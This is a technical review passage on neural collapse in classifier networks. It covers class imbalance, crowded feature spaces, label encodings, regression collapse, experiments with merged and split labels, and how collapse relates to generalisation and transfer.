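A network in minority collapse misclassifies some of its training examples, which puts it outside the terminal phase. *Imbalance Trouble* (Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues, 2022) works out the geometry for networks that fit every example, including the rare ones. It solves for the W and H with the smallest sum of squared entries for which the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class on every example. Gradient descent without penalties tends toward the direction of a stationary point of this problem.

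The solution depends on a single matrix Ẑ, with one row per class and one column per training example. Each column is the example's one-hot label with 1/C subtracted from every entry. With four classes, an example of the first class has the column (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that the optimal scores WH equal Ẑ however imbalanced the classes are.

The geometry then follows from the singular value decomposition of Ẑ, a standard way of writing a matrix as a product VΛUᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular to one another, as are those of U, and Λ is a diagonal matrix of strengths. The inner products between the rows of W, and those between the feature vectors, are

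WWᵀ = VΛVᵀ

HᵀH = UΛUᵀ

These two matrices determine every length and angle. Thrampoulidis and colleagues call the result the simplex-encoded-labels interpolation (SELI) geometry. When all classes are the same size, this geometry is the simplex.

As an example, take four classes, of which two have ten times as many examples as the others. The formulas give these cosines:

| | Equal sizes | Two common, two rare classes (10 to 1) |
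|---|---|---|
| Rows of W, two common classes | −0.33 | −0.46 |
| Rows of W, two rare classes | −0.33 | 0.08 |
| Rows of W, one common and one rare | −0.33 | −0.38 |
| Class means, two common classes | −0.33 | −0.19 |
| Class means, two rare classes | −0.33 | −0.65 |
| Class means, one common and one rare | −0.33 | −0.27 |

The rare classes' rows in W move closer together while their feature vectors move apart, because a class has only one row in W but as many feature vectors as it has examples. A common class reaches the required margin with the smallest total norm by having a long row and many short feature vectors, and a rare class does so with a short row and a few long feature vectors. Since the rare rows are short and close together, the rare features have to spread out to keep their margin. Each class's row and mean also no longer point the same way. The angle between them is about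 8 degrees for a common class and 22 degrees for a rare one.

As in the balanced case, nothing in this calculation depends on what the classes are.

The rare rows merge slowly in this geometry. With four classes, they are still 56 degrees apart at a ratio of 100 to 1 and 33 degrees apart at 1,000 to 1, and they coincide only as the ratio goes to infinity. Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that sufficiently weak penalties rule out minority collapse at any finite ratio. Fang and colleagues did see it at finite ratios, but their experiments used ordinary weight decay and an averaged loss. In an average, each rare example contributes less to the loss as the common classes grow, so a fixed penalty eventually outweighs that contribution.

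The penalties change only the size of the simplex when classes are balanced. With three or more classes of unequal size, the shape also depends on how strong the penalties are, and it approaches the SELI geometry only as they go to zero.

Thrampoulidis and colleagues tested the theory by training ResNet18 and VGG13 on versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 in which half the classes were rare and the common classes had up to 100 times as many examples. Both W and the class means were closer to the SELI geometry than to the simplex. The fit got worse as the imbalance grew and was worse for the class means than for W, so the label matrix predicts the features of real networks only roughly when classes are very unequal in size.

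There is also no proof that gradient descent reaches this geometry. Even for equal classes, the 2021 proof by Ji and colleagues does not rule out that training without penalties moves toward a saddle point. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* (Garrod, Keating and Thrampoulidis, 2025) rules this out for gradient flow in the unconstrained features model, but only when the starting weights have a special structure and the number of classes is a power of two. It leaves unequal classes to future work.

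### More classes than dimensions

A d-dimensional space can hold at most d+1 points that are all equally far apart, which means two on a line, three in a plane, and four in ordinary space. If there are more than d+1 classes, a regular simplex with one vertex per class therefore doesn't fit in a d-dimensional feature space.

A natural replacement is the arrangement that keeps the closest pair of classes as far apart as possible. *A Study of Neural Collapse Phenomenon* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studies gradient descent on the unconstrained features model with any number of classes and dimensions. It proves that, under some conditions on the learning rates and penalties, each class still collapses to a point and W still aligns with these points. As the penalties weaken and the vectors grow, the rows of W approach this arrangement, in which the largest cosine between any two classes is as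 small as possible.

Gao and colleagues call this a Grassmannian frame. The name is slightly inaccurate, because a Grassmannian frame minimises the largest absolute cosine between its vectors, which makes two opposite vectors as bad as two identical ones. Under their theorem, opposite vectors are well separated, as they should be for a classifier.

*Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) measures how far each class's vector is from the other classes taken together, instead of from its nearest neighbour. It predicts the arrangement that makes the smallest of these distances as large as possible. When the feature space has enough dimensions for a simplex, the simplex is the best arrangement under both criteria.

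With d+1 classes in d dimensions, every pair can have a cosine of −1/d, but with d+2 to 2d classes, the lowest achievable cosine for the closest pair jumps to zero. Alcala and colleagues named their paper after this range, the orthoplex regime.

With four classes, cat, dog, car and truck, in a plane, the best arrangement is a square, in which each class has two neighbours at 90 degrees and one class directly opposite. Unlike in a simplex, the placement of the classes changes the geometry, because the cat can be opposite the dog, the car or the truck. With one-hot labels, all three placements give the same loss, because a cat picture's scores are s for "cat" and 0, 0 and −s in some order for the others, and the loss depends only on the score for "cat" and the sum of the exponentials of all four.

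In the model, which class sits next to which is arbitrary, but the choice affects how well a network classifies new pictures. Gao and colleagues trained networks with the class vectors assigned to the classes in different orders, and found that test performance varied widely even though all the networks did equally well on the training set. Rotating the whole arrangement also changed test performance, and they could not explain why.

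A real network starts with similar pictures close together, so it may end up with the cat next to the dog more often than chance would predict. If so, the labels would not be the reason. Independently trained networks that agreed on which classes are neighbours in a crowded feature space would therefore be better evidence of a shared structure in the images than networks that agreed on a simplex, where all classes are equally far apart.

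### Other label vectors

One can also change the vectors that represent the classes, rather than how many classes there are. *The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) studies this in the unconstrained features model with squared error.

They begin with one-hot labels and the bias b. The plain class averages are perpendicular without a bias and form a simplex with a free one. Massion and colleagues connect the two cases by varying λ_b, the strength of the penalty on the bias. For balanced classes, let c = C√(n λ_W λ_H), and suppose that c is below 1. The averages form an exact simplex as long as λ_b is at most c/(1−c). Beyond that point, their inner products are proportional to

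I − β 11ᵀ/C, with β = c / (λ_b(1−c))

Here I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. As the penalty grows, β falls from 1 towards 0, and the averages become closer to perpendicular. With three classes and c = 0.2, the angle between any two averages is 120 degrees for λ_b up to 0.25, about 102 degrees at λ_b = 0.5, and close to 90 degrees when λ_b is very large.

This happens because one-hot vectors are perpendicular and their average is 1/C in every entry. A free bias absorbs that average, so the features only have to match the centred labels. If the bias is heavily penalised, it cannot absorb the average, and the features have to match the original perpendicular vectors. The penalty shifts the whole arrangement relative to the origin, but the classes stay equally far from one another.

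Other label vectors have larger effects, but within-class collapse still occurs with all of them, because the optimisation problem is still the same for examples with the same label. The alignment between W and the class means (NC3) is easier to break. Rotating all the label vectors by the same amount leaves the best features unchanged but rotates W, so NC3 fails. Each row of W then belongs to an output coordinate that mixes several classes. Undoing the rotation restores the alignment, and Massion and colleagues prove that with balanced classes, W and the class means always differ only by a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

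Researchers don't yet know which label vectors lead to a simplex. Massion and colleagues conjecture that with balanced classes, the class averages form a simplex, up to a shift of the whole figure, exactly when the label vectors do. One-hot labels meet this condition, and so do smoothed labels, which give every wrong class the same small share. In both, all pairs of classes are equally similar.

### Continuous targets

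Regression drops the classes altogether. The network predicts t numbers for each input, such as a speed and a steering angle, and the loss is the squared error. Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, define a form of collapse for this setting with three parts:

- The last-layer features shrink onto a subspace with only t dimensions.
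- The rows of W span the same subspace.
- The angles and relative lengths of the rows approach values that depend on how the targets vary together.

In symbols, the last part is

WWᵀ / ‖WWᵀ‖ → (Σ^{1/2} − √γ I) / ‖Σ^{1/2} − √γ I‖

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the targets, Σ^{1/2} is the matrix whose square is Σ, and γ is a positive constant smaller than every eigenvalue of Σ. Uncorrelated targets give perpendicular rows. In their data for Swimmer, a simulated robot, the two targets have a correlation of −0.24. If their variances were equal and γ small, the rows would be about 97 degrees apart.

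Andriopoulos and colleagues tested this on six datasets. In three, the network imitates an expert controlling a simulated robot. In two, it predicts a driver's actions from camera images in a driving simulator, and in the last, UTKFace, it estimates a person's age from a photograph. All three parts of the collapse appeared on every dataset. The collapse did not occur without weight decay, but a small amount was enough to produce it. The unconstrained features model predicts both results.

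The six datasets provide limited evidence for the formula. Two of them have a single target, so the formula holds automatically, because any positive number divided by itself is 1. Two others have almost uncorrelated targets. Andriopoulos and colleagues also chose γ to fit each trained network. The evidence for the low-dimensional subspace is stronger, because almost all the feature variance lay in the first t directions on every dataset.

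Collapse in regression leaves much more information in the features than collapse in classification does. In the unconstrained features model, the best feature vector for an example is a linear function of its target, because minimising squared error plus a penalty on the feature vector is a ridge regression. If the task is to predict age from photos of faces, two faces of the same age therefore have the same feature vector, and faces of different ages lie along a line in order of age.

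Now suppose the same photographs came with one-hot labels, with one class for each year of age and equally many photographs in each class. The optimum would be a simplex, and a face aged 30 would be as far from one aged 31 as from one aged 80. The faces are the same in both cases, but only the numerical targets encode that 30 is close to 31.

### Similarity that comes with the targets

Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, put the two kinds of collapse in one framework. They treat the part of the features that varies with the target as signal and the rest as noise, and they define collapse as the loss of the noise. In their trained regression networks, the geometry of the last-layer features closely matched that of the targets, as measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of vectors arrange the same examples.

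For balanced one-hot labels, the covariance matrix of the targets is proportional to I − 11ᵀ/C, where C is the number of classes. The inner products between the vertices of a regular simplex centered at the origin give the same matrix, up to scale. Classification with squared error is therefore a regression whose targets already form a simplex, and the learned features take the same shape.

Labels that grade the similarity between classes should then produce graded features. Take cat, dog and truck again, with balanced classes, squared error, a free bias and very weak penalties. In the unconstrained features model, the inner products of the class means are then proportional to the square root of the matrix of inner products between the centred label vectors, which is the counterpart of the regression formula. Suppose that a cat's label has some weight on "dog" and a dog's label has the same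 weight on "cat", while trucks keep their one-hot label:

| Cat label (cat, dog, truck) | Angle between cat and dog | Angle between truck and either animal |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 120° | 120° |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | 107° | 127° |
| (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 76° | 142° |

With one-hot labels, placing cats near dogs increases the loss. The same kind of optimisation places them close together when graded labels pair the two classes. It would also place cats near trucks if the labels paired those classes, because the model includes no images that could favour a different arrangement.

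It therefore matters whether the similarity between targets comes from human judgement, as in graded labels written by a person, or from a fact about the world, as it can with measured targets. Rangamani and Unal trained a network on a dataset with four measured running times for each configuration of a matrix-multiplication program. The four times rise and fall together because they measure the same program, and the last-layer features collapsed to about one dimension instead of four. In a synthetic task with ten outputs generated from two underlying dimensions, the features collapsed to about two dimensions.

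Nobody specified how many dimensions these networks should use, but the targets contained the regularity, so any learner could fit it. Two networks that both found it would agree because the numbers they had to predict reflected something real about the program. One-hot labels can't convey similarities between classes in this way. If a balanced classifier with enough dimensions still places cats nearer to dogs than to trucks in its last layer, the similarity must have come from the pictures, and further collapse would erase it.

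## Separating the labels from the images: random, merged and split labels

In an ordinary dataset, images that share a label usually look alike. If a network gives all cats nearly the same features, the cause could be the label or the resemblance between cats. Several experiments separate these two causes by keeping the images the same and changing which of them share a label.

### Random labels

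Zhu and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR10 a random label. Each of the ten new classes contained about 500 images from each original class, such as aeroplanes or cats. Two almost identical photographs of a car usually had different labels, so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them.

They trained ResNet18 and a four-layer perceptron, which has no components specific to images, at various widths. Wider networks made fewer errors on the training set and collapsed further. Once a network was wide enough to memorise every label, its features gathered near the corners of a simplex.

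So collapse does not require meaningful classes, which is what the unconstrained features model predicts. A simplex in the last layer is therefore not evidence that a network has found real categories.

Zhu and colleagues also concluded that the input has minimal influence on collapse, but their experiment doesn't fully support this. A narrow network can't always send similar images to different corners when the labels require it, so the images constrain the result when capacity is limited. The collapse measures also treat each random class as a single group, so they can't show whether the 500 cats in a class still lie closer to one another than to the 500 aeroplanes.

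### Two kinds of picture under one label

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) examined the representations within collapsed classes. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR10 into five pairs (aeroplane with dog, car with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck) and trained a ResNet18 using only the merged labels. The measures for NC1 and NC2, computed for the five merged classes, fell as they do in ordinary training.

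Next, they computed a ten-by-ten matrix of distances between the original classes:

D_ij = average of ‖h − h′‖² over all features h in class i and h′ in class j

If only the labels mattered, aeroplanes would be as close to dogs, which share their merged label, as to other aeroplanes. Images in each class would instead be close to each other and far from the other nine classes, including the one that shares their label, if only the images mattered.

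During training, small distances within each original class appeared in the matrix first, while the merged partners were still far apart. The partners moved together later, after the network had reached 100 per cent training accuracy. Even at the end, the distance between partners was visibly larger than the distance within an original class.

That difference has an exact meaning. Write m_i for the mean of original class i and V_i for the average squared distance of its features from that mean. Then D_ii = 2V_i and D_ij = V_i + V_j + ‖m_i − m_j‖², so

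D_ij − (D_ii + D_jj)/2 = ‖m_i − m_j‖²

The left side would be zero if aeroplanes and dogs had the same mean. In the trained network their means differed slightly, although aeroplane and dog images had the same label throughout training.

A likely reason for the order of events is that a network can classify aeroplanes and dogs correctly without giving them the same features, because both groups only have to be on the correct side of the class boundaries. A filter that responds to one aeroplane tends to respond to others, so aeroplanes move together from the start, whereas dogs need different filters. Once the network classifies both groups correctly, bringing them together lowers the loss only a little, so they come together slowly.

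### Recovering the original classes

To find out how much of the ten-class structure remained, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the original labels from the features. They first used t-SNE, a method that plots high-dimensional points in a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They then divided the plotted points within each merged class into two groups using k-means, a standard clustering method. This gave ten groups without using the original training labels.

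They then trained a linear probe (a linear classifier on frozen features) to predict the ten reconstructed labels. It classified more than 93 per cent of the CIFAR10 test images correctly into the original ten classes. A probe trained on the true labels did about as well, and so did a ResNet18 trained normally on all ten classes.

The procedure did use some outside information. Yang and colleagues told the clustering method how many groups to look for, and they matched the groups to class names by choosing the matching with the highest test accuracy. With two groups in each of five merged classes, only 32 matchings keep each group in its own merged class, so this choice cannot account for much of the 93 per cent.

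More importantly, although the distinction between cats and ships came from the images, the labels of the other classes indirectly helped the network learn it. Cats shared a label with ships, and dogs shared one with aeroplanes, so the network had to distinguish cats from dogs and ships from aeroplanes. The features it needed for this would probably also separate cats from ships, because they look so different.

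### When the merged classes are similar

Cats and ships are easy to tell apart, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with more natural groupings, the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR100, which each contain five related classes. They trained a ResNet18 on the superclass labels and plotted the features of each superclass with t-SNE.

Only some of the original classes separated. Among the vehicles, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed together but separated from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Among the invertebrates, crabs stayed mixed with lobsters, while the other three classes were more distinct. When the researchers grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the classes within each group separated much more clearly.

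Yang and colleagues concluded that the fine structure depends on how similar the inputs are, and that the network's similarities agree well with human ones. But the comparison with random groups has another possible explanation. The official grouping always gives bicycles and motorcycles the same label, while a random grouping usually gives them different labels, which forces the network to learn the difference.

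Their experiments on artificial data are cleaner in this respect. They drew points from eight Gaussian clusters, merged the clusters into four pairs and trained a small network to classify the pairs. They placed the two centres close together in half of the pairs. The features of the two clusters separated less in these pairs than in the others, so the similarity of the clusters affects how much their features separate, even when no other label depends on the distinction.

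### One kind of picture under two labels

Yang and colleagues also did the reverse, splitting each CIFAR10 class at random into two halves and giving each half its own label. The network now had 20 classes, but nothing visible distinguished one half of the cats from the other.

Early in training, the features formed 10 clusters instead of 20, because the two halves of each original class stayed together. The halves moved apart later, as the network memorised which image had which label. At the end of training, the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to the other classes.

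One-hot labels treat all 20 classes as equally different, so the remaining similarity must have come from the images. Here it appears in the arrangement of the class means as well as in the variation around them, so a network that had fully reached NC2 would have lost it from the means.

### An exception and a possible cause

The fine structure appeared in ResNet18 and DenseNet-121 but not in VGG-18. In VGG-18, examples from two classes merged under one label came together as early as examples from the same original class, and the two distances ended up nearly equal, so the labels alone describe its last layer well.

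Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet18 with nine combinations of learning rate and weight decay, and some left much stronger structure than others. Six of the nine, including the one used for the main results, reached exactly zero training error.

They did not explain the VGG result. One possible explanation is that ResNet and DenseNet, unlike VGG, have shortcuts that carry information past intermediate layers. Zhu and colleagues had already remarked that residual designs tend to preserve distances between inputs from layer to layer, which conflicts with collapse. This explanation would fit the pattern, but three architectures that differ in many other ways are not enough to test it.

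### How a collapsed class can stay divided

The reports of collapse are consistent with the recovery of the hidden classes, because NC1 compares the variation within a class with the distance between classes, while separating two subclasses depends only on distances inside the class.

A small calculation shows this. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, use a simple form of the NC1 measure, the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. Suppose the class means have length one, so that the variance between classes is 1. Each class consists of two equal subclasses, at a distance δ on either side of the class mean. Around these two points, the features vary along the same line with a standard deviation of ε. The measure is then

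NC1 = δ² + ε²

A classifier that cuts the line at the midpoint makes errors at a rate that depends only on δ/ε.

| Offset δ | Noise ε | NC1 | Share on the wrong side of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0104 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.000104 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.00000104 | 3 in 10 million |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.000101 | 46 in 100 |

From the first row to the third, NC1 falls by a factor of 10,000, but the subclasses remain just as easy to separate. The second and fourth rows have almost the same NC1, yet the subclasses are in practice perfectly distinct in one and too mixed to separate in the other. We therefore can't tell from an NC1 near zero whether a class still has distinct subclasses. Only exact collapse would rule them out, and training approaches exact collapse without reaching it.

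Yang and colleagues used the original NC1 measure, which can miss even more because it ignores variation outside the directions that separate the class means. Five merged classes have only four such directions, and an offset between cats and ships outside those four does not affect the measure.

*Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) suggests why training would shrink the offset and the noise together. It starts from the premise that deep layers cannot arbitrarily change the features of earlier layers, so real networks usually miss exact collapse. Its model therefore keeps the features near a fixed starting set, such as the features of an intermediate layer.

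Consider a version of this model with a penalty on moving away from the starting set, and take one direction that the classifier ignores. Let z₀ be an image's starting coordinate in that direction and z its final one. Since z does not affect the scores, it only has to minimise

(λ/2) z² + (β/2) (z − z₀)²

where λ is the strength of the penalty on the features and β the strength of the penalty on moving them. The minimum is at z = β z₀/(λ + β). Every image's coordinate shrinks by the same factor, so δ and ε do too. If λ is 99 times β, the variance in this direction falls by a factor of 10,000, while a probe can separate the subclasses exactly as well as before.

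### How the separation arises

Yang and colleagues also proved that a network can learn to separate two groups with the same label. Their data come from four Gaussian clusters with perpendicular centres of equal length. Two clusters are labelled +1 and the other two −1. The network has a single hidden layer and outputs the sum of its hidden units, each of which computes z³/3 for small inputs z.

When gradient descent starts from small random weights, the change in a unit's weight vector w at each step is proportional to

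Σ_i y_i (w · x_i)² x_i

Each input x_i is its cluster's centre plus noise. Inputs in the same cluster all contribute to w along the same centre, but their noise varies in direction. Training therefore makes w depend more on the centres than on the noise in any one input, so inputs from the same cluster get similar features.

For the two clusters labelled +1, the formula increases the projection of w onto each centre, and does so faster when the projection is further from zero. Some units happen to start with a positive projection onto the first centre and a negative one onto the second. Their response to the first cluster grows while their response to the second shrinks towards zero, so these units give the two clusters different features despite the shared label.

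According to the theorem, two examples from one cluster will, with high probability, end up much closer together than two examples from different clusters with the same label. The theorem requires the number of input dimensions to be far greater than the cube of the number of examples, so 100 examples would need well over a million dimensions. It also covers only an early stage of training, when all the units' inputs are still small. It therefore explains how the two clusters become separate, but not why they stay separate once the network has collapsed.

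### How the data affect the degree of collapse

The images also influence how far a class collapses. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) points out that the measurements of Papyan and colleagues varied greatly between datasets. The ratio of variation within classes to variation between them was about 0.0001 on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet, the hardest dataset. Difficulty may not be the only cause, since ImageNet also had a hundred times as many classes and far fewer images in each.

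Hong and Ling (2024), in *Beyond Unconstrained Features*, worked out when the data permit collapse in small networks. They penalised the features directly instead of using weight decay, and they asked whether the best solution is a collapsed one. In a two-layer network with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, collapse is optimal if every class k has a vector β_k such that

β_k · x = 1 for every training input x in class k

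β_k · x ≤ 0 for every training input x in the other classes

Whether such vectors exist depends largely on how the number of input dimensions, D, compares with the number of examples per class, n. If D is at least Cn, the total number of examples, and the inputs are linearly independent, the equations have a solution even with random labels. If D is smaller than n, there are more equations than unknowns and, except in special cases, no solution. CIFAR10 has 3,072 numbers per image and 5,000 training images per class, so for a two-layer network exact collapse would not be optimal at any width. With 300 images per class, exact collapse would be optimal for any labels, as long as the images were linearly independent.

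Between these extremes, tight clusters that lie far apart favour collapse. Hong and Ling studied two Gaussian clusters with centres at μ and −μ and noise of standard deviation σ in each dimension. When D is somewhat larger than n, collapse is very likely to be optimal if σ/‖μ‖ is below a constant times √((D − n)/(D log n)).

Adding another layer removes most of this dependence on the data. If the first layer of a three-layer network has random weights and is wide enough, it turns almost any set of inputs into linearly independent vectors. The remaining layers can then collapse these vectors by class, whatever the labels. This agrees with the random-label experiments, in which collapse depended on width.

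The structure of the data can keep training from reaching this optimum. Hong and Ling trained two-layer networks on two Gaussian clusters for 100,000 epochs. With little noise, NC1 fell below 0.0001 in all but one case. With a lot of noise, it soon levelled off at a much higher value, even when the inputs had enough dimensions for collapse to be optimal.

Kothapalli and Tirer studied the question using kernels, functions that give the inner product between the features of any two inputs. They compared a kernel that describes very wide networks before training with the neural tangent kernel, which describes those networks when trained in small steps. For two well-separated classes on a line, both kernels give approximately the same expected NC1, which depends on the spread and separation of the inputs. The neural tangent kernel stays fixed during training, so it does not account for the additional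 collapse from learning new features.

A third kernel, which adapts to the training data, came closer to the behaviour of a real network with 500 hidden units. But when the classes overlapped and the inputs had 64 or 128 dimensions, the network's NC1 was almost twice what the kernel predicted.

Kothapalli and Tirer also found that in higher dimensions, their artificial data were more collapsed than the network's features. A low NC1 can therefore mean that the inputs were already tightly clustered. Measuring the network's contribution requires comparing its features with the inputs.

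### Whether longer training removes the structure

Yang and colleagues extended one run on the merged CIFAR10 classes to 1,000 epochs, against about 350 in the main experiments. The distance matrix still showed the original classes, and a t-SNE plot of the merged aeroplane and dog class had two clusters. t-SNE exaggerates small gaps, so the plot shows that the groups were distinct but not how far apart they were. If the learning rate was lowered during training, as is usual, the later epochs would also have changed the network less than the earlier ones.

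The training loss is a poor guide to whether collapse has finished, because a network can continue to collapse when its loss has almost stopped changing. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) analyses the decline of within-class variation as a process separate from the convergence of the loss.

For the three-layer network they studied, Wu and Mondelli prove that for any target value of NC1 above zero, the variation falls below that target if regularisation is weak enough and training is long enough, except for a limited total amount of time. But a lower target requires weaker regularisation, so the theorem does not imply that the variation goes to zero at a fixed level of weight decay.

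The theorem also limits only the size of the variation within each class. In one experiment, Wu and Mondelli trained a network on three CIFAR100 superclasses (aquatic mammals, large carnivores and people), using features from a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet as inputs. NC1 fell to a low value, but this could have happened whether or not dolphins and seals remained separable within their class.

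## Whether collapse carries over to new images and new tasks

If a network has found a division that exists in the world, it should place new photographs of dogs, for example, near the ones it was trained on. A shape fitted to a fixed set of images need not extend to new ones. When the labels are random, the training images still gather at the corners of a simplex, although nothing in a new image could predict its label.

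### Train collapse and test collapse

*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) distinguishes collapse on the training set from collapse on new inputs. Its definitions concern only NC1. Let h_t(x) be the features of an input x after t steps of training on n examples.

- Train collapse: there are C distinct points, one per class, and h_t(x) tends to the point for its class for every training example as t goes to infinity.
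- Weak test collapse: for a new input x, h_t(x) also tends to one of C distinct points, but not necessarily the right one.
- Strong test collapse: for a new input x, h_t(x) tends to the point for the most probable class of x.

Both kinds of test collapse have to hold for every size of training set. This makes strong test collapse unrealistic, because it would mean that after training on ten images, one could read the best possible answer for any new image from its features.

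Weak test collapse is possible, since layers added to any trained network could turn its answer into a one-hot vector. Every input would then land on one of C points, whether or not the answer is right. But Hui and colleagues thought ordinary training was unlikely to produce weak test collapse, because the network would have to map a continuous range of images onto only C points.

### What happens to new images

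To measure this, they trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR10, SVHN and STL10 until the loss was close to zero. They divided the average squared distance of features from their class mean by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Unlike the original NC1 measure, this ratio counts variation in every direction.

The ratio fell towards zero on the training images in most settings, with exceptions such as VGG on CIFAR10 and STL10. In every setting, it stayed well above zero on the test images.

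Some of the variation among test images comes from test error. Suppose a network with ten classes sends every test image exactly to a corner of the simplex, but 5 per cent go to a wrong corner, spread evenly over the other classes. The ratio of within-class to between-class variance is then 0.12. With 10 per cent at wrong corners, it is 0.27. Strong test collapse is therefore impossible while the network makes mistakes.

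The test for weak collapse avoids this problem. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR10, Hui and colleagues used k-means to find ten cluster centres among the test features, then measured the distance from each feature to its nearest centre. The variation was smaller but still did not approach zero, so some test features must lie away from all ten centres.

They also varied the number of training images, from 12,500 to 50,000 for a ResNet18 on CIFAR10, and did the same for a VGG11 on FashionMNIST. With more training images, the test images collapsed more and the training images collapsed less. The training images may have collapsed less only because training stopped when the loss reached one millionth. They expect the training variation to reach zero for any number of images if training never stops.

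### Collapse and test accuracy

Papyan and colleagues found that test accuracy usually rose a little during the terminal phase. In *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023), Gao, Xu and colleagues explain this with margins, the amounts by which the correct class outscores the others. The smallest margin on the training set keeps growing as the cross-entropy loss approaches zero, and they prove an upper bound on the test error that falls as margins grow. The explanation is incomplete, because margins also grow when the feature vectors get longer, which does not change any classifications.

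Gao and colleagues also found that test accuracy varies with which class is assigned to which corner and with how the whole arrangement is rotated, both in an ordinary simplex and in a crowded feature space. They fixed the classifier before training and kept the random seed the same, but a different classifier changes the whole course of training, so some of the differences in accuracy may be ordinary variation between runs.

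Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a small transformer on modular arithmetic to study when collapse occurs. On this task, networks often memorise the training examples long before they can answer new ones (grokking). The variation within classes began to fall during memorisation, before the network could generalise. In a second experiment, they added a term to the loss that kept the features of a CIFAR10 classifier from clustering, and its test accuracy did not fall.

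Together with the random-label results, this is good evidence that collapse on the training set is neither sufficient nor necessary for accuracy on new images. Hui and colleagues give another example, networks that train for less than one pass through a very large dataset. These never fit the data closely enough to collapse, but they can match the accuracy of networks that collapse.

### When collapse does extend

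Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion. For two classes P and Q, they measure collapse by

V(P, Q) = (Var_P + Var_Q) / (2 ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²)

where Var_P is the average squared distance of the features in class P from their mean μ_P. Their first result concerns new images from the training classes. With high probability,

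V on new images ≤ (V on training images + B) (1 + A)²

A and B depend on how much averages over a class's training images differ from averages over all possible images of that class, relative to the distance between the class means. If the network's weights are bounded, both should shrink roughly as 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class. Collapse therefore extends to new images if each class has many training images and the class means stay well apart.

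The second result covers classes that were not in the training set, assuming that they and the training classes are random draws from the same pool. The expected V for two new classes is then at most the average V over the training classes, plus terms that shrink roughly as 1/√l, where l is the number of training classes.

This result also requires that every feature map training might select keeps all classes in the pool at least a minimum distance apart. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee this. A network that was never trained to distinguish two species of warbler may well map them to nearly the same point.

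When V is small, a few examples are enough to learn a new class. Suppose a classifier has to distinguish k new classes, estimates each class mean from n examples and picks the nearest mean. Its expected error is at most

16 (k − 1) V (1 + 1/n)

With five classes and five examples of each, the bound is 76.8 V, so it guarantees better results than guessing only if V is below about 0.01. The bound is much tighter if the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution.

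Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 classes. V fell during training, both on new images from the training classes and on new classes. Networks trained on more classes had lower V and higher accuracy on the new classes. On Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, their best method classified 74.7 per cent of images correctly after seeing five examples of each of five new classes, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

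However, V stayed relatively large on new classes in every dataset except EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters. Training on more classes also made those classes collapse less, because the task was harder. Accuracy on new classes was higher on all three benchmarks with a network from the first 60 epochs than with networks from epochs 90 to 100. On the Mini-ImageNet task, the earlier network reached 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.4 per cent for the later ones. So the most collapsed features were probably not the best ones for new classes.

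### A fixed training set or a growing one

Hui and colleagues define test collapse for a fixed training set, as training time goes to infinity. They object that Galanti and colleagues, whose theorems describe what happens as the numbers of images and classes grow, did not demonstrate test collapse in this sense.

Both can be right about the same network. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* proves that the within-class variance over all possible images differs from the variance over the training images by at most a quantity of order 1/√n, for n training images per class. Even if training brings the variance on the training images to zero, the bound allows a variance of up to a constant divided by √n on new images. Longer training does not lower this limit, but four times as many training images would halve it. The experiments of Hui and colleagues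 with different numbers of images are consistent with this.

Under stronger assumptions, including that a linear boundary can separate the classes in the original data, Wu and Mondelli show that gradient flow on their three-layer network leads to approximate within-class collapse and to a test error that approaches zero as the training set grows. They agree with Hui and colleagues that collapse on the training set does not by itself imply a small test error, which is now the common view.

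Testing a network as its training set grows is the fairer way to judge whether it has learned a concept, since we shouldn't expect a learner to master one from ten examples. But a network that passes this test has only learned to recognise a division already present in its labels.

### New classes inside old ones

Transfer is worse for tasks that divide the training classes more finely. Hui and colleagues imagine a network that learns to sort ten kinds of image into two superclasses of five kinds each. If it reaches even weak test collapse, it maps every image to one of two points. A classifier that uses these features can give only one answer per point, so it can be right about at most one kind in five, or 20 per cent of the images.

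Real networks don't collapse fully on test images. If they did, Yang and colleagues' probe for the merged CIFAR10 classes could have reached at most 50 per cent accuracy, and it reached far more.

Hui and colleagues then tested whether partial collapse also does harm. They trained a ResNet18 to separate four CIFAR10 classes of objects from four classes of animals, and saved the network at different stages. They then trained all the layers of each saved version on 10,000 other images to distinguish all eight classes. They did the same with a small network that first learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones and then learned all ten digits. On both datasets, the more collapsed versions ended with lower accuracy on the finer task.

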